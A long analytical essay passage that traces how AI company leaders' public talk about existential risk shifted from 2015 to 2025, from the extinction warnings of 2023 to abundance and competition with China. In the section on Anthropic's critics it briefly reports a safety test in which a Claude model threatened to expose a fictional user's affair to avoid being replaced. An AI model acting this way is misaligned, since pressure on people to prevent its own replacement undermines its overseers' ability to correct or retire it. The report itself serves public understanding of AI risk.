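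Musk's 8 December email to Altman is direct evidence that the launch was a recruitment pitch. He wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A founder who fully believed his own warnings would need talented staff just as badly, so the email is weak evidence about whether the worry was real. Ambition also played a part. Almost nine years later, Altman wrote that the founders were "excited to try to make our mark on history".

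In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

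The promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival had the right values and took enough care, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause also applied only if OpenAI was behind, and OpenAI said elsewhere in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the commitment in 2018, since it was a non-profit without a significant business, and the commitment may have reassured researchers who disliked the idea of joining a race. It would have required a sacrifice that showed OpenAI's sincerity only if the time had come to honour it.

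OpenAI continued to cite the clause after becoming a commercial success. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, lists it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the new document does not mention stepping aside. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website that June. But the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

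### Amodei's route to Anthropic

In 2016, while a researcher at Google, Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described ways a learning system might cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision, and one rewarded only for moving a box quickly may knock over a vase on the way. Amodei and his co-authors argued that researchers could study such accidents without speculating about superintelligence. DeepMind studied similar problems the following year, running algorithms through simple grid-based games to learn how to switch off a dangerous system and prevent unintended side effects, Fortune (2017) reported.

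"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" largely avoids the subject of extinction, so it is weak evidence on that question. It is rather good evidence that Amodei cared about safety, because he did technical work that other researchers could check, at a time when he had no company to promote. The paper was also effective at recruiting machine-learning researchers, because those who would have been embarrassed to discuss killer robots could work on problems such as how to stop a robot from knocking over a vase.

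Amodei moved to OpenAI the same year and helped develop GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI announced it in 2019 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model before the end of the year. OpenAI was worried about fairly ordinary misuse, not a global catastrophe.

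Critics suspected a publicity stunt. Withholding the model did bring OpenAI attention, in the same year that it created a for-profit arm to raise capital. But OpenAI had said in its Charter a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, so it did not invent this reason for the press. Altman now calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing systems in stages so that society can adjust. Later sceptics could also cite the episode as an example of a warning about harm that did not occur.

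In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. By their account, they expected models to keep getting more capable as developers gave them more computing power, but thought that this alone would not make the models safe. They wanted a company whose leaders agreed on both points. Amodei has denied the popular story that he left because of OpenAI's commercial deal with Microsoft, and says it was more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's.

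Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at a famous laboratory, which insincere people might have hesitated to do. But they gained a company of their own, and its concern about safety set it apart from their old employer and suited its first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, had spent years funding research on existential risk and had been an early backer of DeepMind. Founders seeking investment from him would have made much the same pitch whether or not they were sincere.

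Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

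## 2023: company heads speak of extinction

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, an audience member at Altman's interview with the journalist Connie Loizos asked him for his best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the best case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy. He said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and that he thought it was important to say so.

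Altman moved at once to a smaller danger. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he says that in the short term he worries about accidental misuse of a very powerful system, and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He adds that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they imagine AGI. In 2015 he had also written that a machine need not be evil, but his point then was that an indifferent machine could still kill everyone. In the interview, he used the same idea to explain why his short-term worry was misuse. The headline of Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023), an article in Fortune, quotes "lights-out for all of us" without the remark about misuse.

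In February, OpenAI wrote of the risks of AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It added that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, and that it would be delighted if they were right. It feared both a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals and an autocratic government that got far ahead of everyone else. It also accepted in principle that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

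Most of these limits would apply only at some unspecified time in the future. Independent review before training, for instance, might become important "at some point". In the blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critic compared OpenAI to an oil company that neither regrets its past drilling nor plans to stop, but promises to do an amazing job later. He wondered whether profit would tempt OpenAI to keep waiting for a final proof of danger that would never come. OpenAI had not said what it would accept as proof.

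### The March letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, count more than 30,000 signatories. They also describe an angry response from researchers who studied the harms AI was already causing and thought the letter dwelt on speculative ones.

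Musk was the most famous signatory, and a headline carried by Good Morning America (2023) put his name first among the tech leaders warning of "out-of-control" AI. The pause would have required very little sacrifice from him, because he had no frontier model to stop training. It would have most affected OpenAI, which he had left five years earlier. In July, before the six months were up, he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. This broke no promise, because the letter asked the laboratories to stop together and none of them had. But someone who thinks a race is too dangerous to continue needs a good reason to enter it, so the signature is weak evidence of what Musk believed.

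Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. In May, however, Altman told senators under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin in the next six months. OpenAI might therefore have given up less by signing than its refusal suggests, though refusing left it free to change its plans.

### Altman before the Senate

Altman made those remarks on 16 May to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It was his first testimony to Congress, according to The Express Tribune.

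The hearing gave company heads an unusually good opportunity to speak frankly. CNN (2023) reported that ChatGPT's success had set off a race among the companies and worried some lawmakers, and Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier. Several senators thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and wanted to avoid repeating the mistake. Senator Dick Durbin summed up the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again" and said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation.

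Congress also had no licensing bill before it, so Altman could support regulation without taking a position on specific clauses. Europe was further along, since two committees of the European Parliament had backed draft AI rules the week before, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Candour about the risks was also unlikely to drive customers away, because the public was already using ChatGPT enthusiastically and could see that it posed no immediate threat to life.

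According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. He also supported independent audits and wanted companies to publish their test results. He said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023).

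IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that she disagreed with the call for a new regulator. Altman's enthusiasm for a new regulator did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that when he next appeared before Congress, in 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down.

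He was much less definite about the danger than the remedy. He discussed disinformation more concretely than any other harm. With an election due the following year, he called AI models' ability to manipulate and persuade people one of his areas of greatest concern. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones.

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman had been writing about human extinction, but he did not correct the senator. He talked about jobs and advised the committee to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

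Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and suggested that it surely wasn't unemployment. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and said this could happen in many ways. He added, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," which CBS News (2023) used as the caption for his photograph.

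Later, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed the licensing agency, safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. He was evidently willing to discuss measures against extinction once a senator raised the subject.

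Altman was plainer about the risks in writing, though a reader might have had to look for the statement. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) begins with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI, but a footnote cites the February essay, in which OpenAI had called the risks existential. Six days after the hearing, he signed an essay that used the word "existential" in its third paragraph.

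Altman was probably vaguer in person because of his audience. They had come to talk about elections, jobs and songwriters' royalties, and he might have lost their attention if he had answered with the end of the world. The oath does not explain his vagueness, since it hardly constrains what a witness says he fears. It mattered more for his passing claim that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

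### An atomic agency for superintelligence

Altman had mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the senators as a precedent, admitting that it sounded naive. On 22 May he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, developed the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

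They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could create a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year, similar to the pacing Amodei proposed in 2026. They also expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely systems were deployed. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

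The comparison with nuclear inspection is strongest on detection. Nuclear inspectors track uranium, and AI inspectors could track chips and electricity, because training a frontier model takes a large number of chips, which few factories can make. But a trained model is a file, and once thieves have copied it, inspectors have no material like uranium to track.

The IAEA has far less power than OpenAI wanted for a similar body for AI. It checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it cannot force a government to stop, and the established nuclear powers kept their bombs. An authority that could hold back the most advanced AI projects would have to restrain the leading companies in the most powerful countries. That is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on. The IAEA was founded twelve years after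 Hiroshima, and by OpenAI's estimate the world might have only ten years to set up an equivalent for AI.

None of this would have applied to OpenAI's existing products. Altman and his co-authors thought the risks of current systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and they opposed licences or audits for models well below the threshold. They argued that strict rules for weak systems would distract the authority from the dangerous ones. This position was also convenient for OpenAI, which sold current systems and had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as inherently high-risk.

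The essay also gives two reasons for building superintelligence. OpenAI expected it to make the world much better, and thought that preventing it would require something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed it, but Zuckerberg and Huang did not. Musk, who had signed the more demanding letter in March, was not on the list at publication.

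Signing the one-sentence statement did not commit the three men to any action. The statement proposed no measures, set no deadline and gave no probability of extinction, so a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign beside a person who put it at one in two. The March letter had called on companies to pause some of their work, which is probably why the three men signed the May statement but not the March letter.

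However, once the three company heads had signed the statement on 30 May, nobody could reasonably think that the great threat to humanity they had in mind was unemployment. A senator could still suppose that of Altman two weeks earlier.

Critics suspected that talk of extinction was a way to sell AI, since a technology that might end the world would seem powerful. A *Nature* editorial argued that year that such talk encouraged investment and let a small group of executives dominate the debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence that it had caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They also pointed out that academics, politicians and philanthropists had signed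 the statement without sharing the executives' financial interests. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, so he is not a neutral party. But the timing supports their explanation, because ChatGPT had made the industry fashionable months before anyone signed the statement.

### Bioweapons, promises and Bletchley

In July Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee and gave a much more specific warning. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that an attacker cannot easily find in textbooks or through a search engine, and Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to see how much of it an AI model could supply. Models at the time could supply parts of it, but only unreliably. Amodei thought models might supply the rest within a few years, which would allow many more people to attempt a large attack. He asked Congress for better security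 around chips and models and a system of testing and auditing.

Altman had told the senators that things could go quite wrong. Amodei described how this could happen and roughly when, so biologists could test his claim and anyone could later check his forecast. His example didn't depend on machines with goals of their own, a danger he also mentioned but placed further off. A senator who thought rogue machines absurd could still worry about a terrorist using a capable AI assistant.

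Days earlier, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to let outsiders test their systems before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased models from theft. These commitments were more demanding than the extinction statement, though nobody could penalise a company that broke them. Meta took part even though Zuckerberg had not signed the statement in May, so a company could evidently agree to test its models without agreeing that AI might cause human extinction.

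In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Company heads attended alongside ministers, and countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. Hassabis had called for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the state of climate science for governments. His proposal was milder than OpenAI's for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a scientific panel can inform governments but has no power to inspect data centres or delay models.

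About two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Pringle (2023) reports in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod* that, at his first public appearance afterwards, Altman said he did not mind being a lightning rod for people's fears about AI.

### LeCun, Ng and Gomez disagree

Some of the sharpest objections that year came from inside the industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argued that people who feared a machine takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. Humans seek to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, he said, and intelligence alone does not produce that urge. Designers would set a machine's goals and could build in limits. He also thought that the language models of the day were far too crude for anyone to design safeguards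 against their distant successors.

The best reply to LeCun is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, even if it has no urge to dominate. Altman had used this argument in 2015, and Swoboda and colleagues set it out. Designers could avoid the problem by specifying exactly what they wanted, but that is difficult, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. LeCun could answer that engineers correct their mistakes as they go, as they did with aircraft. The dispute then depends on whether they would get a second chance with a machine more intelligent than themselves. Altman shared some of LeCun's impatience, as his January remark about AI that "wakes up" shows, but the two men drew very different conclusions about regulation. Meta was giving its models away for others to build on, and licences would have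 made that harder.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, said he could not see a plausible route from AI to human extinction. He thought AI was more likely to help people survive other dangers, such as the next pandemic. He also accused large companies of encouraging this fear to bring about licensing rules that they could afford to follow but smaller, open-source competitors could not.

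His accusation fits the incentives fairly well. OpenAI's proposal explicitly exempted open-source projects below the threshold, so it would not have affected most start-ups at first. But as ordinary models improve, a threshold that only three or four companies can reach may cover many more within a few years, unless the regulator keeps raising it. Ng's argument is weaker as an explanation of why people were afraid. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest award with LeCun for their work on the same methods, left Google in May so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and he was not seeking a licence. A company's motive for repeating a warning is also no guide to whether the warning is true. Amodei's testimony offered at least part of the missing explanation of how AI could cause extinction, though even a terrible epidemic would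 fall short of that.

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained that doomsday scenarios were getting too much attention compared with immediate and tangible risks. Many academics shared this complaint, and it has some force because governments have limited time. But Swoboda and his co-authors found no proof that attention to one kind of risk came at the other's expense. In Altman's hearing, at least, the senators spent far longer on elections, copyright and local newspapers than on extinction.

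## 2024 and 2025: from extinction to abundance and competition

In September 2024, sixteen months after he signed the statement on extinction, Altman published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction. Amodei followed in October with a much longer essay on the good AI could do, and Zuckerberg with a short one in July 2025. Over 2024 and 2025, the heads of American AI companies also spoke less about restraining their industry and more about keeping it ahead of China's. A leader can be optimistic about AI without wanting a race, and vice versa, so the two changes need separate explanations.

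### Essays about abundance

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman promised "massive prosperity" and suggested that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. He admitted that it would "not be an entirely positive story", and the harm he discussed was disruption to jobs. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he did not try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. He came closest when he mentioned "extremely high-stakes challenges", a phrase that McKay's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* singled out in an otherwise very optimistic essay.

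In the essay's most frightening passage, Altman warned that if the world did not build enough infrastructure, AI would be scarce, people would fight wars over it, and it would become mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy was cheaper computing power. Heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that this requires a lot of energy and chips. OpenAI needed both for its own work. In 2015, Altman had proposed regulation as the remedy for AI's dangers.

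Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* explained why he and Anthropic usually write about AI's risks rather than its benefits. He argued that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks, so attention to the risks does more good. He also thought that companies praising their own technology sound like propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets, and he worried that a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously. But he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

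In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei wrote that he focuses on AI's risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate action can change the risks. This is a good answer to those who call him a pessimist, since someone can work on preventing disasters and still expect things to go well. He also worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. That worry applies to the essay itself, since Anthropic also needed investors, and Amazon put another $4 billion into the company the following month.

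Amodei's central claim is that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, his preferred term for systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Talent seems to limit the supply of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a very large number of AI researchers could work on them at the same time.

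From this he guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and some experiments depend on the results of others. He also expects clinical trials to delay progress less than critics think. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months.

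If he is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He is less confident about poverty. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and calls economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to believe AI will favour democracy or peace, since it also gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He thinks people can find meaning without being the best at anything, but has no clear answer to how they will earn a living once AI can do nearly everything cheaply.

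Amodei set out to describe a world in which everything goes right, so he says little about catastrophe. He dismisses the possibility of a misaligned AI in a parenthesis ("we're back to talking about risks"), and the danger he discusses most is an autocracy armed with AI. Yet his forecast makes his 2023 warning about biological weapons more plausible, because an AI that could make ten CRISPR-sized discoveries a year would presumably also be a great help to someone designing a disease. He did not publish a companion essay on the dangers until January 2026, when he wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive.

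In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Scientists were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. He thought robots might soon build other robots, along with the factories and data centres to run them. In 2015 he had warned that self-improving software might speed up suddenly, but he now expected people to find the process "impressive but manageable" because progress was "one smooth curve". To support this, he pointed out how strange the present would have seemed in 2020 and how used to it people had become. That is some evidence that people adapt to useful tools, but very little evidence about whether they could control a machine much more intelligent than themselves.

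Near the end, Altman turned to safety and proposed first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling against their long-term interests. Most readers will recognise that problem, but the example doesn't explain why he once thought humanity might not survive.

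In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* was more sympathetic. It described the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade, starting with a title that makes the arrival of superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. Altman was still concerned about AI that October, when he explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* why he worried more about AI influencing people by accident than about AI deliberately taking over.

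In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of roughly 600 words, Zuckerberg gave safety two sentences. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", without naming any, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a shift and a possible sign that Meta would stop giving away some of its models. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. Meta would lose little by being more cautious, because keeping its best models private would also prevent competitors from using them for free.

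Zuckerberg described his competitors' plans in more detail than any other threat. He accused unnamed companies of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence, probably through devices such as its glasses. He published the letter hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*.

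### Democracies against autocracies

Altman had begun to write about national rivalry before any of these essays. In a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024, he argued that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was no third option. He asked for tighter security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and an international body to set norms. He had proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, but he now treated the agency as only one of several possible models. The main danger he now described was that authoritarian governments would get ahead.

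Amodei made a similar argument in "Machines of Loving Grace". In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. The Franck Report had warned in 1945 that an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. Amodei relies on the promise of shared benefits to make peaceful acceptance more attractive, but an autocrat may not believe the promise, or may care more about staying in power. The strategy also requires the democracies to move fast, which leaves them less time to make their own systems safe.

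Two events then made the rivalry feel urgent. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a GPT-4-level model for just $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that this figure and the very low price of the company's next model, R1, sent technology stocks plunging. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

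Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. He had made that case a few weeks earlier with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and now thought the restrictions were working. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he judged that DeepSeek's models fell short of the best American ones after accounting for release dates. He expected the cost of a given level of ability to keep falling for everyone, and companies to spend the savings on more capable models. Chips would then become more valuable, and it would matter more who had them.

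Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew almost the opposite lesson from the same event. It argued that a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently, and that the controls might be speeding China up. Both views could be partly right, since the shortage may have made Chinese engineers more efficient, but American companies can copy published methods and apply them to many more chips. In that case, the controls slow China down only if the best models continue to need enormous numbers of chips.

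The controls would also hinder DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic's. Amodei wrote that he would not focus on whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his, though he called many claims about the threat greatly overstated. A Hugging Face post, *Anthropic CEO*, paraphrased his message as fear of China's autocratic government rather than DeepSeek's researchers, and said it had some validity. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on LessWrong asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down the most original of DeepSeek's models.

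Amodei kept raising his older fears after he took up this subject. In a February interview with Schneider (2025), host of the podcast ChinaTalk, he said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would generate information about bioweapons, although he did not think it was dangerous yet. In 2023 he had presented this danger to the Senate as a reason to test all companies' models, including Anthropic's, and now he also treated it as a reason to worry about a Chinese one.

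That month, governments and company heads met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice-President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because such rules may protect the company more than the public. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity and wanted more attention at the next one to security risks and the speed of progress.

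OpenAI adapted more readily. In March, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked it to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and for a strategy to spread American AI abroad, and cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. Anthropic also pressed for export controls in its submission, but it wanted the government to build its own ability to test models for national security threats. OpenAI's proposal differed sharply from the licences Altman had supported in 2023, because companies could decline to take part.

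### Altman returns to the Senate

In May 2025, two years after his first testimony, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy regulation and had called the hearing to discuss how America could win the AI race.

Altman did not renew his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. He had said at TED in April that, having learned more about how government works, he no longer thought the agency was quite the right proposal. He added that he still wanted outsiders to test very advanced models.

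He moved further on approval before release. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States copied Europe and created a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. The question was loaded, and Altman could in principle reject a broad European system while still favouring licences for a handful of the strongest models. But such licences are also a form of prior approval, and he did not defend them in his answer.

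His position on safety standards changed similarly. In 2023 he wanted the agency to set them. In 2025, when a senator asked whether the federal standards institute needed to set standards for AI, he said he thought it could help but was not necessary.

The best case for Altman's sincerity is that he had come to see regulation as a greater threat to the American lead in AI. In 2015 he thought American companies were too far ahead for a little regulation to matter, but in 2025 he told senators that the lead over China was not large. If he believed that, he had a reason to want lighter rules. But it does not explain why the danger should now matter less, since a closer race leaves every developer with less time for safety work.

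### Anthropic's critics

In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress had put into a budget bill and much of the industry wanted. He wrote that AI was changing far too quickly for a ban of that length. As an example of the risks, he described an Anthropic test in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being replaced. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

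He instead proposed a federal rule that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce serious risks. This was modest by the standards of 2023. A company could comply and still release any model it liked, whereas the agency Altman had proposed could have revoked its licence.

Even so, Anthropic soon drew criticism from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why optimism about AI should come with fear. He compared advanced AI to a real and mysterious creature, a comparison Altman had rejected for GPT-4 in 2023. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering to bring about regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

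The details of the state laws give the accusation little support. Anthropic had just endorsed a California law on frontier AI whose heaviest duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that included Anthropic and excluded nearly every start-up. Sacks had a better argument about reputation, because a company known for its caution may win customers who want a reliable supplier. But that reputation had also become a liability in Washington. In 2023 senators of both parties welcomed warnings about AI, so a company head risked very little by giving one. By October 2025 a warning could anger officials who influenced federal contracts and export rules, so Anthropic's continued warnings are better evidence of sincerity than its leaders' signatures on the extinction statement.

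Amodei defended the company mostly by showing that it was on the government's side, whereas in 2023 he could have defended a warning simply by arguing that it was true. He pointed to the company's Pentagon contract, its support for much of Trump's AI plan, and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The next month, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied having said this. In January 2026, looking back on 2025, Huang complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling "doomer" stories about the end of the world. He thought such talk discouraged the investment that would make AI safer and more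 useful.

This argument is fair for ordinary faults such as invented facts, which developers have reduced by spending money on better models. It is much weaker for a danger that grows as models become more capable, because the same investment increases both the danger and the means of dealing with it. Huang also had a large financial stake in the dispute. That April the American government had blocked sales of a chip Nvidia designed for China, which cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei was among the best-known supporters of such controls. Nvidia still agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

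### Explaining the change

Altman's op-ed and the first two optimistic essays appeared before the November 2024 election and before most American politicians had heard of DeepSeek, so neither Trump's victory nor DeepSeek can have started the shift.

Altman's optimism also predates 2024. The Marketing AI Institute traces it to a 2021 article in which he predicted that AI would generate enough wealth for everyone to have what they need, if society managed it responsibly. Few people outside the industry noticed the article. In February 2023, OpenAI warned of "massive risks" but said the upside was so great that it did not think stopping AI development forever was possible or desirable. Altman therefore seems to have believed in abundance all along, but changed how much he said about the danger.

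Altman might have become less afraid because nothing terrible had happened, but that should have reassured him very little. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and several companies had trained models well beyond GPT-4. This counts against anyone who expected a disaster soon after GPT-4, but in 2023 Altman and his co-authors had described the risks of current systems as ordinary and feared only much more powerful ones. The companies' own tests were also becoming more worrying. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In July, a month after Altman had compared misaligned AI to a social media feed, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons.

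Fundraising explains the timing of the essays better than their contents. Some readers suspected that "The Intelligence Age" was part of a fundraising campaign, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*. OpenAI was then raising around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and Axios wrote that this gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. But talk of catastrophe had not scared investors away before. Microsoft announced a large investment in OpenAI in January 2023, the same month as Altman's "lights out" remark.

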